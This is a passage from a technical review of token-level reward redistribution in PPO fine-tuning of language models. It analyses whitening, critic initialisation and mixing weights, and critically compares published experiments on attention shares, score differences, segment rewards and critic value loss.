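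Newer versions of TRL can penalise responses that never emit the end-of-sequence token. The example command in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation sets this penalty to 1.0. When token rewards are score differences, the whole penalty belongs on the last token. If a method of shares deducts the penalty from R first, it spreads the penalty over the response. By the argument about finished responses, part of the penalty then no longer counts against the tokens that let the response run on.

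### Whitening the token rewards

Whitening acts on token rewards, so its effect depends on how the score is split across tokens. Let the scores have mean zero and standard deviation σ across responses, and let every response have T tokens. The calculation leaves out the KL term at first.

With a terminal reward, one of the T tokens has a reward with variance σ² and the others have zero reward. The variance over tokens is then σ²/T and the standard deviation is σ/√T. Dividing the rewards by this standard deviation multiplies every return by √T/σ, so the returns have a standard deviation of √T.

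With equal shares, each token gets R/T, which has a standard deviation of σ/T. Dividing by it gives returns with a spread of T.

Independent score differences behave like the terminal case. Their variances must add up to σ² (ignoring Φ(x)), so each has a standard deviation of σ/√T.

| T = 100, σ = 1 | Spread of token rewards | Spread of returns after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 0.1 | 10 |
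| Independent score differences | 0.1 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 0.01 | 100 |

Real prefix scores are unlikely to move independently. In places in the printed summary, the score jumps up and down by about 2 at each token. If it does this throughout while the final scores have a spread of 1, the returns after whitening have a spread of 0.5. The KL term also enters the standard deviation. If the penalties vary by 0.02 per token, the figure for the terminal score barely changes, from 10 to 9.8, but the figure for equal shares falls from 100 to about 45, because the shares are smaller than the penalties.

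Whitening the sum of the score and the KL penalty doesn't change their relative weight, because both are divided by the same number. Whitening the token scores before subtracting the penalty would make β = 0.02 in the example act like 0.002 with a terminal reward and like 0.0002 with equal shares.

TRL's version of whitening restores the mean after dividing. If m is the mean token reward and s the standard deviation, the new reward is (r − m)/s + m. Multiplying by s to return to the original units gives

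r − m(1 − s),

so every token pays a fixed charge of m(1 − s). The critic can learn the average charge still to come, but it cannot make the charge the same for a response that stops and one that continues.

With an average score of 2, σ = 1 and T = 100, the mean token reward is 0.02. With a terminal reward, s = 0.22 and the penalty for 100 extra tokens is about 1.55 units of score. With equal shares, s = 0.01 and the penalty is 1.98. Both are much larger than the KL penalty of 0.06 for 100 extra tokens in the earlier example. If the average score were −2, each extra token would add a bonus of the same size. Under this flag, the reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore affects response length even with a terminal reward.

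### What standardised advantages hide

Standardising the advantages removes any common scale or offset from the policy loss, so the loss is the same for returns with a spread of 10 or 100, provided the critic fits both equally well. The critic's targets keep the units of the reward, so its squared error is 100 times larger than with unscaled returns in the terminal case, and 10,000 times larger with equal shares.

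Many trainers also clip the critic's updates. In Lambert's sample code, the critic's loss at each token is the larger of two squared errors, one for the new forecast and one for the new forecast clipped to within 0.2 of the old one. Once a forecast has moved 0.2 towards its target, the clipped error is larger and no longer depends on the network, so the gradient is zero. Chan and colleagues use the same limit. Moving a forecast by one standard deviation of the returns takes about 5 batches with unscaled returns, 50 after whitening a terminal reward and 500 after whitening equal shares, if we ignore the influence of other tokens on shared weights.

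Value clipping also matters without whitening. If a response scores 8, roughly the average that Chan and colleagues' film-review policies reached, a critic that starts near zero needs at least 40 batches to reach the terminal target. When the score is split equally across the tokens, the targets at λ = 1 fall from 8 at the first token to almost zero at the last, so the critic's predictions for late tokens are nearly right from the start of training.

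The same scaling affects the critic's loss. Before the critic has learned anything, its mean squared error is R² for a terminal reward and about R²/3 for equal shares, because the targets are smaller on average. A lower loss under redistribution is therefore weak evidence of a better critic unless one divides the loss by the variance of the targets.

Standardisation also has side effects on the policy. Suppose the advantages in a 53-token summary have a standard deviation of 1, and redistribution adds a spurious 5 to each of three tokens. The standard deviation rises to about 1.5, and the updates for the other 50 tokens shrink by about a third.

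Scale also matters for Li and colleagues because they add a supervised loss on the fine-tuning data, with a coefficient of 8 in most runs and 1 in others. Their printed algorithm does not standardise the advantages. If the trainer doesn't either, a split that produces larger advantages also strengthens reinforcement learning relative to the supervised loss, which could explain part of any difference between schemes.

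Their experiment with separate reward models for helpfulness and harm has two versions. One combines the rewards before GAE, as half the difference between them. The other uses two critics to compute two sets of advantages, then subtracts a learned multiple of one set from the other. Because GAE is linear, combining before or after it gives the same result if the multiple is fixed and the critics match. Standardising each set before the subtraction would break this equivalence, because it would remove the difference in scale between the two sets before the multiple is applied.

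### Where the critic starts

The derivation for score differences showed that a critic copied from the reward model counts the prefix scores twice. The pipeline of Huang and colleagues uses such a copy. TRL's older trainer instead uses a value head, one extra layer on the policy network, so its critic starts with nothing from the reward model. Lambert notes that research has not established best practices for learning a value function from a language model.

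When the critic and policy share a network, the critic's gradient flows into the layers that also produce the policy's probabilities. Chan and colleagues give the critic's loss a weight of 0.1 relative to the policy's. If whitening makes the critic's errors 10 or 100 times larger, this weight no longer keeps their effect on those layers small.

The algorithm in Li and colleagues' appendix takes an initial critic as an input, separate from the policy, but does not say where that critic comes from. This affects how to interpret their results, because a critic copied from the reward model, unlike one initialised from the language model, would already have given the terminal-reward baseline the prefix scores.

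### The mixing weight for score differences

With the weighted mix, the score-difference rewards become w(Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) and the last token gets R − wΦ(s_T), which is equivalent to using wΦ as the potential. The rewards over the response sum to R − wΦ(x), as Li and colleagues also derive, and the reward-to-go at token t is R − wΦ(s_t). The ideal critic is V − wΦ, and with it the one-step errors are the same for every w.

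The mixing weight therefore matters only while the critic is inaccurate. For a fixed critic, the mixed advantage is a weighted average of the terminal and redistributed advantages, because GAE is linear in the rewards. In the earlier three-token example, with the critic at zero and λ = 0.95, the advantages at w = 0.5 are 0.81, 0.70 and 1.05, each halfway between its terminal and redistributed values.

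If the critic starts as c times Φ, the first advantages at λ = 1 are R − (c + w)Φ(s_t). A critic copied from the reward model has c = 1, so lowering w from 1 to 0.5 reduces the double count from 2Φ to 1.5Φ, and only w = 0 removes it.

With a critic at zero, the best w brings wΦ as close as possible to the expected final score. If the prefix scores point in the right direction but are twice as large as they should be, the best w is 0.5. If they point in the wrong direction, any positive w is worse than zero. After the word "leave" in the printed summary, the next token's weight rises from 0.65 at w = 0 to 2.97 at w = 0.5 and 5.28 at w = 1. Sweeping w in training therefore partly tests how well the reward model's prefix scores are scaled, so a good w for one reward model may not suit another.

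Li and colleagues also test a variant that spreads the prompt's score, Φ(x), equally over the response's tokens, so that the rewards add up to exactly R. This makes each token's reward depend on the length of the finished response again. In the earlier length example, with Φ(x) = −1, the added reward-to-go at token 100 is −0.01 for stopping and −0.505 for continuing, which favours short responses. Adding Φ(x) to the first token's reward instead would give the same total without the length effect.

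### The mixing weight for shares

For shares of the finished response, let U_t = α_t + … + α_T be the unpaid share, the part that token t and later tokens receive. The reward-to-go of the mixture is

R · [(1 − w) + w · U_t].

At the first token the bracket is 1 for every w. It then falls towards 1 − w, the minimum set by the terminal part. If the shares are equal, U_t = (T − t + 1)/T. The last column of the table below uses the earlier example of two responses with a score of 1, one ending at token 100 and the other continuing to token 200. The other two columns assume T = 200 and β = 0.02.

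| w | Weight on R at the last token | Effective KL coefficient at the last token | Spurious gain from continuing at token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 4 | 0.495 |

Mixing in terminal reward corrects the last token's KL coefficient much better than it corrects the length bias. Even 10% terminal reward lowers the coefficient from 4 to 0.19, but the length bias shrinks only in proportion to w. At w = 0.5 the advantage is still biased, and a perfect critic would not remove that bias.

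Chan and colleagues' first formula adds the shares to the full terminal reward, giving a reward-to-go of R(1 + U_t). Halving this gives R(½ + ½U_t), the mixture at w = 0.5. Adding the shares is therefore the same as mixing them equally with the terminal reward and halving β. Standardising the advantages removes the doubled scale from the policy loss, but the penalty is still half as large relative to the score, because that ratio is set before GAE runs. An adaptive β would gradually undo the halving, because the KL divergence would exceed its target and the controller would raise β.

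Chan and colleagues justify the mixture partly by noting that multiplying the original reward by a positive constant does not change the optimal policy. With a KL penalty in the objective, this scaling does change the optimal policy, because it changes the reward's weight relative to the penalty. The mixture avoids this problem because its two parts always add up to R.

### Reported settings

| | Chan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
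|---|---|---|
| γ | 1 | 1 |
| λ | Not listed | 0.95 |
| β | Starts at 0.2, adapts towards a KL target of 6 | 0.02 for question answering and summaries, 0.1 for helpfulness and harm |
| Mixing weight w | Swept from 0 to 1 on film reviews, not listed elsewhere | 1, except 0.5 for summaries with LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 |
| Score scaling and clipping | Off | None in the pseudocode |
| Reward whitening | Off | None in the pseudocode |
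| PPO clipping range ε | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Limit on critic updates | 0.2 | None in the printed loss |
| Critic | Value head, loss weight 0.1 | Separate network, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Supervised loss coefficient | None listed | 8, or 1 with LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 outside the helpfulness and harm task |

Chan and colleagues almost certainly used λ = 0.95, which Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation gives as TRL's default. The documentation also gives defaults of γ = 1, a starting KL coefficient of 0.2 and a KL target of 6, and these three match their tables exactly. They kept every PPO setting the same across reward schemes within a task. Since whitening and score scaling were off, the calculation with 10 and 100 does not apply to their comparison of attention shares, equal shares and terminal rewards, but it would apply if someone repeated the comparison with whitening on.

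Two entries in the appendix of Li and colleagues look like mistakes. Their list of settings gives a top-k of 1 for sampling, which would make the policy always pick its most likely token and leave PPO nothing to compare. They probably meant top-p, a sampling limit that has no effect at 1. Their printed PPO objective also divides the current policy's probability by the reference model's, where PPO normally uses the policy that wrote the response. With that ratio, clipping would remove the incentive to raise a token's probability more than 20% above the reference model's, which is hard to reconcile with the large KL divergences in their training curves.

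The values of β in the two papers are not comparable, because neither team scales the score. Even within Li and colleagues' experiments, the effective strength of β = 0.02 differs between tasks. On question answering with LLaMA, plain PPO raised the average score from −1.85 to 1.46, a gain that equals the penalty on about 165 units of KL divergence. On summaries, it raised the score from −0.05 to 0.22, which equals the penalty on about 13 units. The penalty was therefore much stronger relative to the available reward on summaries, so any comparison of redistribution across the two tasks also compares two strengths of KL penalty.

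## Training experiments: PPO with redistributed and with terminal reward

According to the derivations, score differences should help only while the critic is poor, which means mainly in short runs and on long responses. Shares of the finished response should help under the same conditions, but they also bias the update, and a better critic does not remove that bias. Training runs can test these predictions. Two teams ran the most direct comparisons with a terminal reward, each testing its own method.

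### Attention shares and equal shares on three tasks

Chan and colleagues trained models on three tasks. GPT-2, a small model, learned to write positive film reviews, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's raw output for "positive" minus its output for "negative". GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, learned to summarise Reddit posts. A 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model learned to give helpful answers in a single turn, scored by a 3-billion-parameter reward model. To fit the two larger policies on one GPU, they froze the weights, compressed them to 4 bits and trained only small adapter layers. Within each task, they changed only how the total reward was split across tokens.

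| Average reward during training, with 95% interval | Attention shares | Terminal reward | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

These are averages over the course of training, so a method that learns faster scores higher even if every method ends at the same level. On film reviews, training with attention shares needed fewer than half the steps to reach the best level achieved with the terminal reward, and it also finished higher. That result comes from ten runs with different random seeds. Chan and colleagues do not say how many seeds they used for the other two tasks. If the intervals for those tasks each come from a single run, they measure how much the reward fluctuated within that run, and a repeat could differ by more.

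On dialogue, equal shares gained 0.66 over the terminal reward and attention shares gained 0.77. Equal shares carry no information about which tokens mattered, so about 86% of the gain from attention shares came from giving some reward at every token. On film reviews, equal shares did worse than the terminal reward, and their intervals do not overlap. A possible reason, based on the derivations, is that equal shares weaken the score towards the end of a response while the KL penalty stays at full strength, and they bring little benefit in a short response because the terminal reward already reaches the early tokens.

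The team also tried taking the attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. On film reviews, this did slightly better than equal shares and about as well as the terminal reward, with a lot of overlap between runs. The reward model's attention therefore seems to help on this task in a way that a merely plausible weighting of the words does not.

### Responses of enforced length

Chan and colleagues ran the clearest test of the delay problem by forcing the film reviews to be 20–30, 40–60, 90–110 or 140–160 tokens long. At the short lengths, the methods ranked as before. At the longer ones, training on the terminal reward became unstable, and many runs found a good policy and then lost it. The terminal-reward runs that kept a good policy did about as well as those on shorter reviews. Every dense scheme, including equal shares, stayed stable and reached higher rewards on long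 reviews than on short ones.

This is what GAE predicts for a poor critic. With a critic at zero and λ = 0.95, which the team almost certainly used, the first token's advantage contains this fraction of the score:

| Response length in tokens | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 29% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Equal shares | 58% | 37% | 20% | 13% |

The experiment is also biased in favor of the share methods. Their main flaw is that they give a token spurious credit for making the response longer, and here the policy could lengthen the response only a little. With a score of 1, continuing from token 140 to token 160 instead of stopping gains a spurious 0.12, compared with 0.495 in the earlier example, where the policy could double the length. A run with unrestricted length would test both effects at once.

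Chan and colleagues say that they did not search widely for better PPO settings, so some other setting might have stabilised training with the terminal reward. A higher λ is an obvious candidate, since it would slow the same decay. The experiment does establish that, at a common default setting, equal shares protect long responses without tuning.

In the dialogue task, they also compared the final models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judge picks the better of two answers. The judge preferred the model trained with attention shares 69.3% of the time. The dialogue scores were positive on average, which makes the share methods push towards longer answers, and automatic judges tend to favour those. Without response lengths, it is hard to know how much of the 69.3% reflects better answers.

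### The sweep of w and the reward–KL curve

On film reviews, Chan and colleagues varied the mixing weight w from 0 to 1, again with ten seeds for each value. The average reward rose steadily with w, and every value above 0.1 beat the terminal reward by a statistically significant margin. They caution that w = 1, the best value here, may not be the best elsewhere.

The derivations gave some reason to expect the best w to be below 1, since even a little terminal reward corrects the KL balance at the last tokens. This correction matters less for short reviews, because the last token's effective KL coefficient under equal shares grows with response length. Attention shares may need even less correction if the reward model attends strongly to the end of the text. The sweep therefore provides little evidence about which w to use on long answers.

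They also plotted the average score against the average KL divergence during training. At almost every level of divergence, attention shares had the higher score. With the terminal reward, divergence overshot and then came back down as training converged. The higher score at the same divergence is good evidence of better optimisation, because it raises E[R] − β KL for every value of β. A plausible cause is the imbalance between score and penalty under a poor critic, which makes the policy diverge on late tokens instead of where a change would raise the score most.

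### Score differences on questions and summaries

Li and colleagues tested score differences with larger models and no compression, on eight GPUs. For question answering they used Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts with seven answers each, which GPT-4 ranked. For summaries they used the Reddit dataset TL;DR. All PPO runs in the table used λ = 0.95 and β = 0.02. The last column is the gain over the terminal reward divided by β, which is the extra KL divergence that would cancel the gain in the penalised objective.

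| Test-set score | Before PPO | Terminal reward | Attention shares | Score differences | Extra KL that the gain pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 | 101 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 | 83 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | −1.014 | 4.155 | – | 4.504 | 17 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 | 5 |
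| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | −3.022 | 0.623 | – | 1.668 | 52 |

Using score differences gave the highest score in all six settings. The gain was 0.004 on TL;DR with LLaMA, but on Nectar with LLaMA3 it more than doubled PPO's improvement.

According to the derivations, this gain can come only from errors in the critic, and the amount of training fits that explanation well. The reinforcement-learning stage used 5,000 prompts for Nectar and 92,846 for TL;DR, each for three epochs. With 8 responses per GPU, that is roughly 230 updates on Nectar and 4,350 on TL;DR. Nectar responses could also run to around a thousand tokens, whereas summaries are short. On Nectar, the critic had little time to learn and λ kept most of the score from reaching early tokens, so the frozen reward model's scores for unfinished text helped a lot. On TL;DR, the critic had enough time to learn, and the schemes nearly tied for LLaMA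 and LLaMA3.

Qwen2.5 does not fit this account, because its gain was small on Nectar and large on summaries. The TL;DR runs with LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 were also the ones that used w = 0.5. Tuning w gives the new method a setting that the baseline does not have. The tables contain one number per run, with no repeats, so the Qwen2.5 result could be an exception or chance.

In the sweep of w on Nectar with LLaMA, the curve rose from w = 0 to w = 1, as it did for attention shares on film reviews. By the earlier calculation of the first advantages, one would expect the curve to keep rising up to w = 1 if the prefix scores predict the final score and the critic did not start as a copy of the reward model. With a critic copied from the reward model, the same sweep might well peak at a lower w.

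### Higher scores at higher divergence

Li and colleagues' comparison on Nectar differs from the film-review curve because the run with score differences had both the higher score and the higher KL divergence. Divergence jumped early in training and then levelled off, while the score kept climbing.

One way to judge such a run is to weight its divergence by β, as in the last column of the table. On Nectar with LLaMA, the redistributed run did better on PPO's objective unless its divergence exceeded the plain run's by about 101, which is a large margin. On TL;DR with LLaMA, an extra divergence of 0.2 would reverse the result.

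Even a better penalised objective shows only that the run got further in the same number of steps. Both schemes have the same optimum, which lies far from the reference model at β = 0.02, so a faster run will usually have both a higher score and a higher divergence. Plain PPO might reach the same score and divergence with more updates or a lower β. Running the baseline at several values of β and comparing scores at equal divergence would settle whether it does. Attention shares passed a test of this kind on film reviews, but score differences have not yet been tested this way on Nectar.

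Li and colleagues also had GPT-4, which was outside the training loop, judge each model's answers against those of the model before PPO, and in some cases directly against those of the plain PPO model. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points.

| GPT-4 margin | Terminal reward, against the model before PPO | Score differences, against the model before PPO | Score differences, against terminal reward |
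|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | 2.0 | 39.0 | 13.5 |
| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | – |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | 15.0 | 33.0 | 8.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | 59.5 | 57.0 | 5.5 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 | – |

Almost all the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 prompts per comparison and a standard error of about 5 to 7 points on each margin. PPO clearly improved the model in three of the six settings but not in the other three. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, the reward model's score rose by 1.66, but GPT-4's margin barely moved. Li and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing TL;DR, that GPT-4 and the reward model do not always agree. On Nectar, GPT-4 is also not a very independent judge, because the reward model was trained on its rankings.

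People preferred the redistributed models too. Twenty participants each chose the best of three answers on ten questions per dataset. On Nectar they chose the redistributed model's answer 42.0% of the time, plain PPO's 23.5% and the original model's 20.0%. On TL;DR the figures were 46.5%, 36.5% and 10.0%. If all participants saw the same ten questions, these results cover only ten prompts per dataset.

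### Two rewards at once

The helpfulness and harm experiment is harder to interpret because it has two scores. In one version, Li and colleagues trained on half the difference between them, so that quantity is the objective PPO was maximising, apart from the KL penalty. With LLaMA, using score differences raised this objective from 0.50 to 0.65. With LLaMA3, it lowered the objective from 7.66 to 7.50, because helpfulness fell by more than harm did.

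With two critics, score differences improved both scores for both models. For LLaMA3, helpfulness rose from 15.36 to 16.57 and the harm score fell from 0.03 to −0.10. The evidence for redistribution is therefore stronger with separate critics for the two scores than with one critic for their difference, although the theory gives no reason to expect this if the critics are equally good.

### The prompt term and the leave-one-out runs

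When Li and colleagues spread the prompt's score Φ(x) evenly over the response, the score on the Nectar test set fell from 3.475 to 2.772. They take this as evidence that Φ(x) is a useful starting value.

The length pressure this variant creates could have hurt it, but the harm should also appear on the training prompts, where the two variants scored almost the same (3.345 and 3.339). Their win rates against the original model on the test set were also close, at 97.83% and 97.54%.

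The main run may simply have had a lucky test score.

| Nectar, LLaMA | Training set | Test set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, terminal reward | 2.156 | 1.455 | −0.70 |
| PPO, score differences | 3.345 | 3.475 | +0.13 |
| PPO, score differences with Φ(x) spread evenly | 3.339 | 2.772 | −0.57 |
| RLOO | 1.264 | −0.079 | −1.34 |
| RLOO with score differences | 0.298 | 0.253 | −0.05 |

The main run is the only one that scored higher on the test set than in training. If its score had dropped by about 0.6 from training to test, like that of the variant with the spread prompt term, its test-set gain over plain PPO would be about 1.3 instead of 2.0. The gain on the training set is 1.2, which is still substantial and probably a better estimate of the improvement.

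The two RLOO runs, with four responses per prompt, should match if the implementation adds up the token rewards as verl does. But plain RLOO's training score is 0.97 higher, and its test score is 0.33 lower.

Li and colleagues say that the redistributed rewards work with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, but they do not explain how the token rewards enter RLOO. If the implementation summed the rewards, two identical procedures differed by 0.97 through chance alone, and many of the gains in the main table are smaller than that. If it kept the token positions, for instance by giving each token its own reward-to-go, the update changed and the result is real, but it applies to a different algorithm from standard RLOO.

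In the helpfulness and harm runs, redistribution raised RLOO's helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 and its harm score from 0.85 to 2.05, so the combined objective fell from 0.24 to 0.11. Both values are below the model's 0.28 before training. Chance alone seems unlikely to have moved both scores so far, which suggests that redistribution changed the update. Whether or not it did, the RLOO results cannot support the claim that redistribution helps PPO.

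### The noise test

Li and colleagues argue that even a poor redistribution can produce good results. To test this, they added random noise to the reward of every token except the last and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward, so that the return stayed the same. The noise was normally distributed, with a standard deviation of α times that of the token rewards in the response, for α up to 1. Score differences with noise beat the terminal reward on Nectar at every α tested.

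This test is easier than it looks. Write n_i for the noise on token i. The reward-to-go at token t changes by

−α (n_1 + … + n_{t−1}),

which has a mean of zero whichever token the policy picks. For a given critic, GAE is linear in the rewards, so the expected advantage is the same with and without noise, at every λ. Only the variance grows. At λ = 0.95 and α = 1, a token far from the end gets noise of about 3.2 times the spread of the token rewards, and the last token of a 200-token response gets about 14 times.

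The test therefore shows that PPO tolerates a good deal of extra variance. It does not cover redistributions that are wrong in a consistent direction, such as shares that reward the policy for lengthening its response, or prefix scores that rise after certain words for no good reason. These errors do not average out. A harder test would add a fixed bonus to the prefix score after every comma, for example. An accurate critic would cancel the bonus, but with a poor critic the policy would learn to write commas.

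In a separate quality check, twenty people looked at the token rewards for ten responses each and judged 97% of them reasonable. The questionnaire covered only the most important words. It is sensible for token rewards to highlight these words, but PPO requires the change in expected score at every token, which people cannot judge by eye.

### Attention shares in the two studies

Chan and colleagues found that attention shares did better than the terminal reward on two of three tasks, but Li and colleagues found that they did worse in all four settings tried with PPO. On Nectar, attention shares achieved 43% of the terminal reward's improvement with LLaMA and none of it with LLaMA3. GPT-4 preferred the LLaMA3 model's answers from before PPO 52.5% of the time and its answers from after training with attention shares 28.0% of the time.

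The two studies disagree mainly about long, open-ended answers, which Chan and colleagues tested with a dialogue task and the other team tested with Nectar. On summaries, attention shares performed about as well as the terminal reward in both studies, slightly better in one and slightly worse in the other.

Several differences between the studies could explain it:

- The critic. Chan and colleagues used a single extra layer on the policy network and batches of 16 responses. Li and colleagues used a separate critic network. A weak critic hurts the terminal reward most, so the first set-up leaves more room for any dense reward to win.
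- The scores. In the dialogue task they were around 6 and positive. On Nectar with LLaMA they started at −1.8 and crossed zero during training, so a share of the score changed sign along the way. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the LLaMA3 scores were positive and attention shares still failed.
- The reward model's attention. Both the bias and the training signal depend on where it falls. Different reward models may well differ here, and neither team reports how the attention was distributed.
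- The control of divergence. Chan and colleagues adapted β towards a target, while Li and colleagues kept it fixed.
- The tuning. Each team had more reason to tune its own method than its competitor's.

λ is probably not the cause, because both teams seem to have used 0.95.

Critic quality is the most convincing of these explanations because it fits the derivations. Attention shares can compensate for a bad critic but add their own bias, so they should help when the critic is weak and hurt when it is reasonable. Both studies fit that pattern, as does the strong result for equal shares on the dialogue task. But no one has varied the critic while holding everything else constant, and the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

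### Segment rewards

Other researchers train a new reward model that gives dense rewards directly. This changes the information in the reward as well as its timing, so a gain over plain PPO does not measure the effect of redistribution alone.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, reward short stretches of text instead of tokens. They argue that a token is often a fragment of a word and that a reward model reading left to right cannot judge it fairly. A new segment begins wherever the fine-tuned model is unsure of the next token (prediction entropy above 1.75), and segments average around ten tokens. The reward model scores each segment, and training fits the average of a response's segment scores to human preferences between whole responses. PPO splits each segment's score equally among its tokens. The critic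 is initialized from the language model rather than the reward model, and β is 0.01.

The trained models were compared on AlpacaEval 2.0, using a win rate that corrects for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests.

| Phi3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length on AlpacaEval, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.89 | 25.1 | 1,473 |
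| Terminal reward | 27.05 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| Token rewards | 27.82 | 27.2 | 1,940 |
| Segment rewards | 31.05 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| Segment model, paid at the end | 27.15 | 30.9 | 2,079 |
| Ordinary reward model, paid per segment | 14.39 | 11.1 | 691 |

Segment rewards also outperformed the terminal reward with two other models. On the length-controlled measure, they scored 26.19 versus 19.39 with Phi3.1-mini, and 25.11 versus 21.20 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

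The method in the last row takes intermediate rewards from an ordinary reward model, and it did far worse than no PPO at all. It appears to use the reward model's output at each segment as the reward, rather than the change in that output, so the sum no longer telescopes. If the output is −5 at each of ten segments, the response gets a total reward of −50, and the policy learns to stop early. The outputs that Huang and colleagues printed were indeed almost always negative before the end, and the average response here shrank to 691 characters. The result confirms that one cannot simply add up prefix scores, but it is not evidence against using their differences.

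The row above it is a control in which the same segment model gave a single reward at the end. The gain over the ordinary terminal reward disappeared, so the benefit seems to come from giving rewards during the response. The comparison is not exact, because the single reward is the average of the segment scores, while the dense version adds them up, and a sum depends on the number of segments.

Because of that dependence, segment rewards beat the terminal reward only when they are normalised by position. Yin and colleagues subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation that both vary with the segment's relative position in the response. The length-controlled score was 19.64 without normalisation, 17.34 with a single mean and standard deviation for all segments, and 20.30 with statistics from the last segments alone. These scores are all well below the terminal reward's 27.05, and all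 three variants produced longer responses than the full method. If the average reward is positive, every extra segment adds to the return, which is the same per-token penalty or bonus that whitening creates. Subtracting a mean at each position removes most of this effect.

Yin and colleagues also tested how to split the reward within each segment. Assigning a segment's whole reward to one token gives the same return as splitting it equally across the segment's tokens, so comparing the two is a fair test of redistribution over a short distance.

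| Reward within a segment | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at one token | 25.98 | 34.53 | 39.1 |
| Split equally | 31.05 | 34.53 | 34.0 |
| Full reward repeated on every token | 26.34 | 23.48 | 23.0 |

Splitting the reward equally among a segment's tokens did better on one measure, the same on another and worse on the third. With λ = 0.95, 60% of the reward still passes back over ten tokens, so there is little delay left to correct and a mixed result is unsurprising. Repeating the reward on every token multiplies it by the segment's length, which changes the objective, and the responses became much shorter.

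### Token rewards from a labelling model

In *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to suggest web searches from a user's history. LLaMA 3 70B labelled each word of a suggested query as relevant or irrelevant, and a separate model learned to predict those labels for every token. PPO then used the predictions as token rewards.

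On public search logs, the share of relevant queries was 41.25% with supervised training only, 47.65% with plain PPO and 50.00% with token rewards. On two datasets from a commercial search engine, token rewards raised relevance from 85.05% to 88.85% and from 87.50% to 91.45%. The same LLaMA 3 model judged relevance, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to that model's judgments. The team reports a commercial deployment, which is somewhat reassuring, but gives no user data.

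The rewards do not add up to a fixed score. An irrelevant token is labelled 1 and a relevant one 2, so if PPO uses these labels directly, even an extra irrelevant token raises the return. The team had to multiply each reward by a penalty that stays near 1 up to a suggested length and then falls towards zero. With its steepness set to 1, the penalty halves the reward six tokens past that length. Rewards computed as score differences don't need this penalty, because an extra token's reward is only the change it makes to the score.

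Ouyang and colleagues also point to smoother training curves, with a reward standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.08 for token rewards and 0.30 to 0.34 for plain PPO. But the two runs optimise different rewards on different scales, and an average over many token rewards varies less than a single score. Ouyang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that under a sentence-level reward the advantage is close to zero for every token before the end. This holds for tokens far from the end when the critic is uninformative. With a trained critic, every token has a nonzero advantage, as in the four-token example.

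Reinforced token optimization, the method of Zhong and colleagues, starts with DPO and needs an extra training stage, which Li and colleagues criticize. It too adds a new source of information about quality, so the control that Yin and colleagues used would suit it well. One could sum the DPO-based token rewards, give the sum at the last token and train again. The total reward would be the same, so any remaining gap between the two runs would come from the timing of the rewards.

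## Measurements of the critic and of the GAE setting λ

The usual explanation for the gains in those runs is that token rewards help the critic learn, which gives PPO better advantages. Chan and colleagues support this with a plot from their dialogue task, where the value loss (the critic's squared error) was much lower with attention shares than with the terminal reward. They infer that dense rewards make the targets less noisy, so the critic converges faster and becomes more accurate. They offer this as one reason the automatic judge preferred the resulting model.

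Later work gives good evidence that a better critic improves the policy. The claim that redistribution produces a better critic rests mostly on that plot, which can't support it.

### Why a lower value loss can come from the same critic

An untrained critic already has a loss about two thirds lower under equal shares than under a terminal reward, because the targets shrink along the response. The gap persists once the critic has learned the average score but nothing about any particular response. If every response has T tokens, λ is 1 and the scores have variance σ², such a critic's squared error averages σ² with a terminal reward. With equal shares the average is

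σ² (T + 1)(2T + 1) / (6T²),

which is 0.34σ² for 100 tokens and approaches σ²/3 for longer responses. The loss falls by two thirds although the critic has learned nothing more about quality.

Chan and colleagues' plot is for attention shares, where the reduction depends on which tokens the reward model attends to. If the last token gets 30% of the attention and the other tokens split the rest equally, the average is about 0.46σ². Uncertainty about the response's length would add back some error.

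A λ below 1 also distorts the loss, because the critic's target then includes its own later predictions. The loss therefore partly measures how consistent the critic's predictions are with each other. The table is for a critic that always outputs zero, on a 100-token response with a score of 1.

| Value loss of a critic stuck at zero | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | 1.00 | 0.10 |
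| Equal shares | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The four losses differ by a factor of up to 35, but the critic is equally useless in all four cases. Chan and colleagues' loss curves probably reflect both effects.

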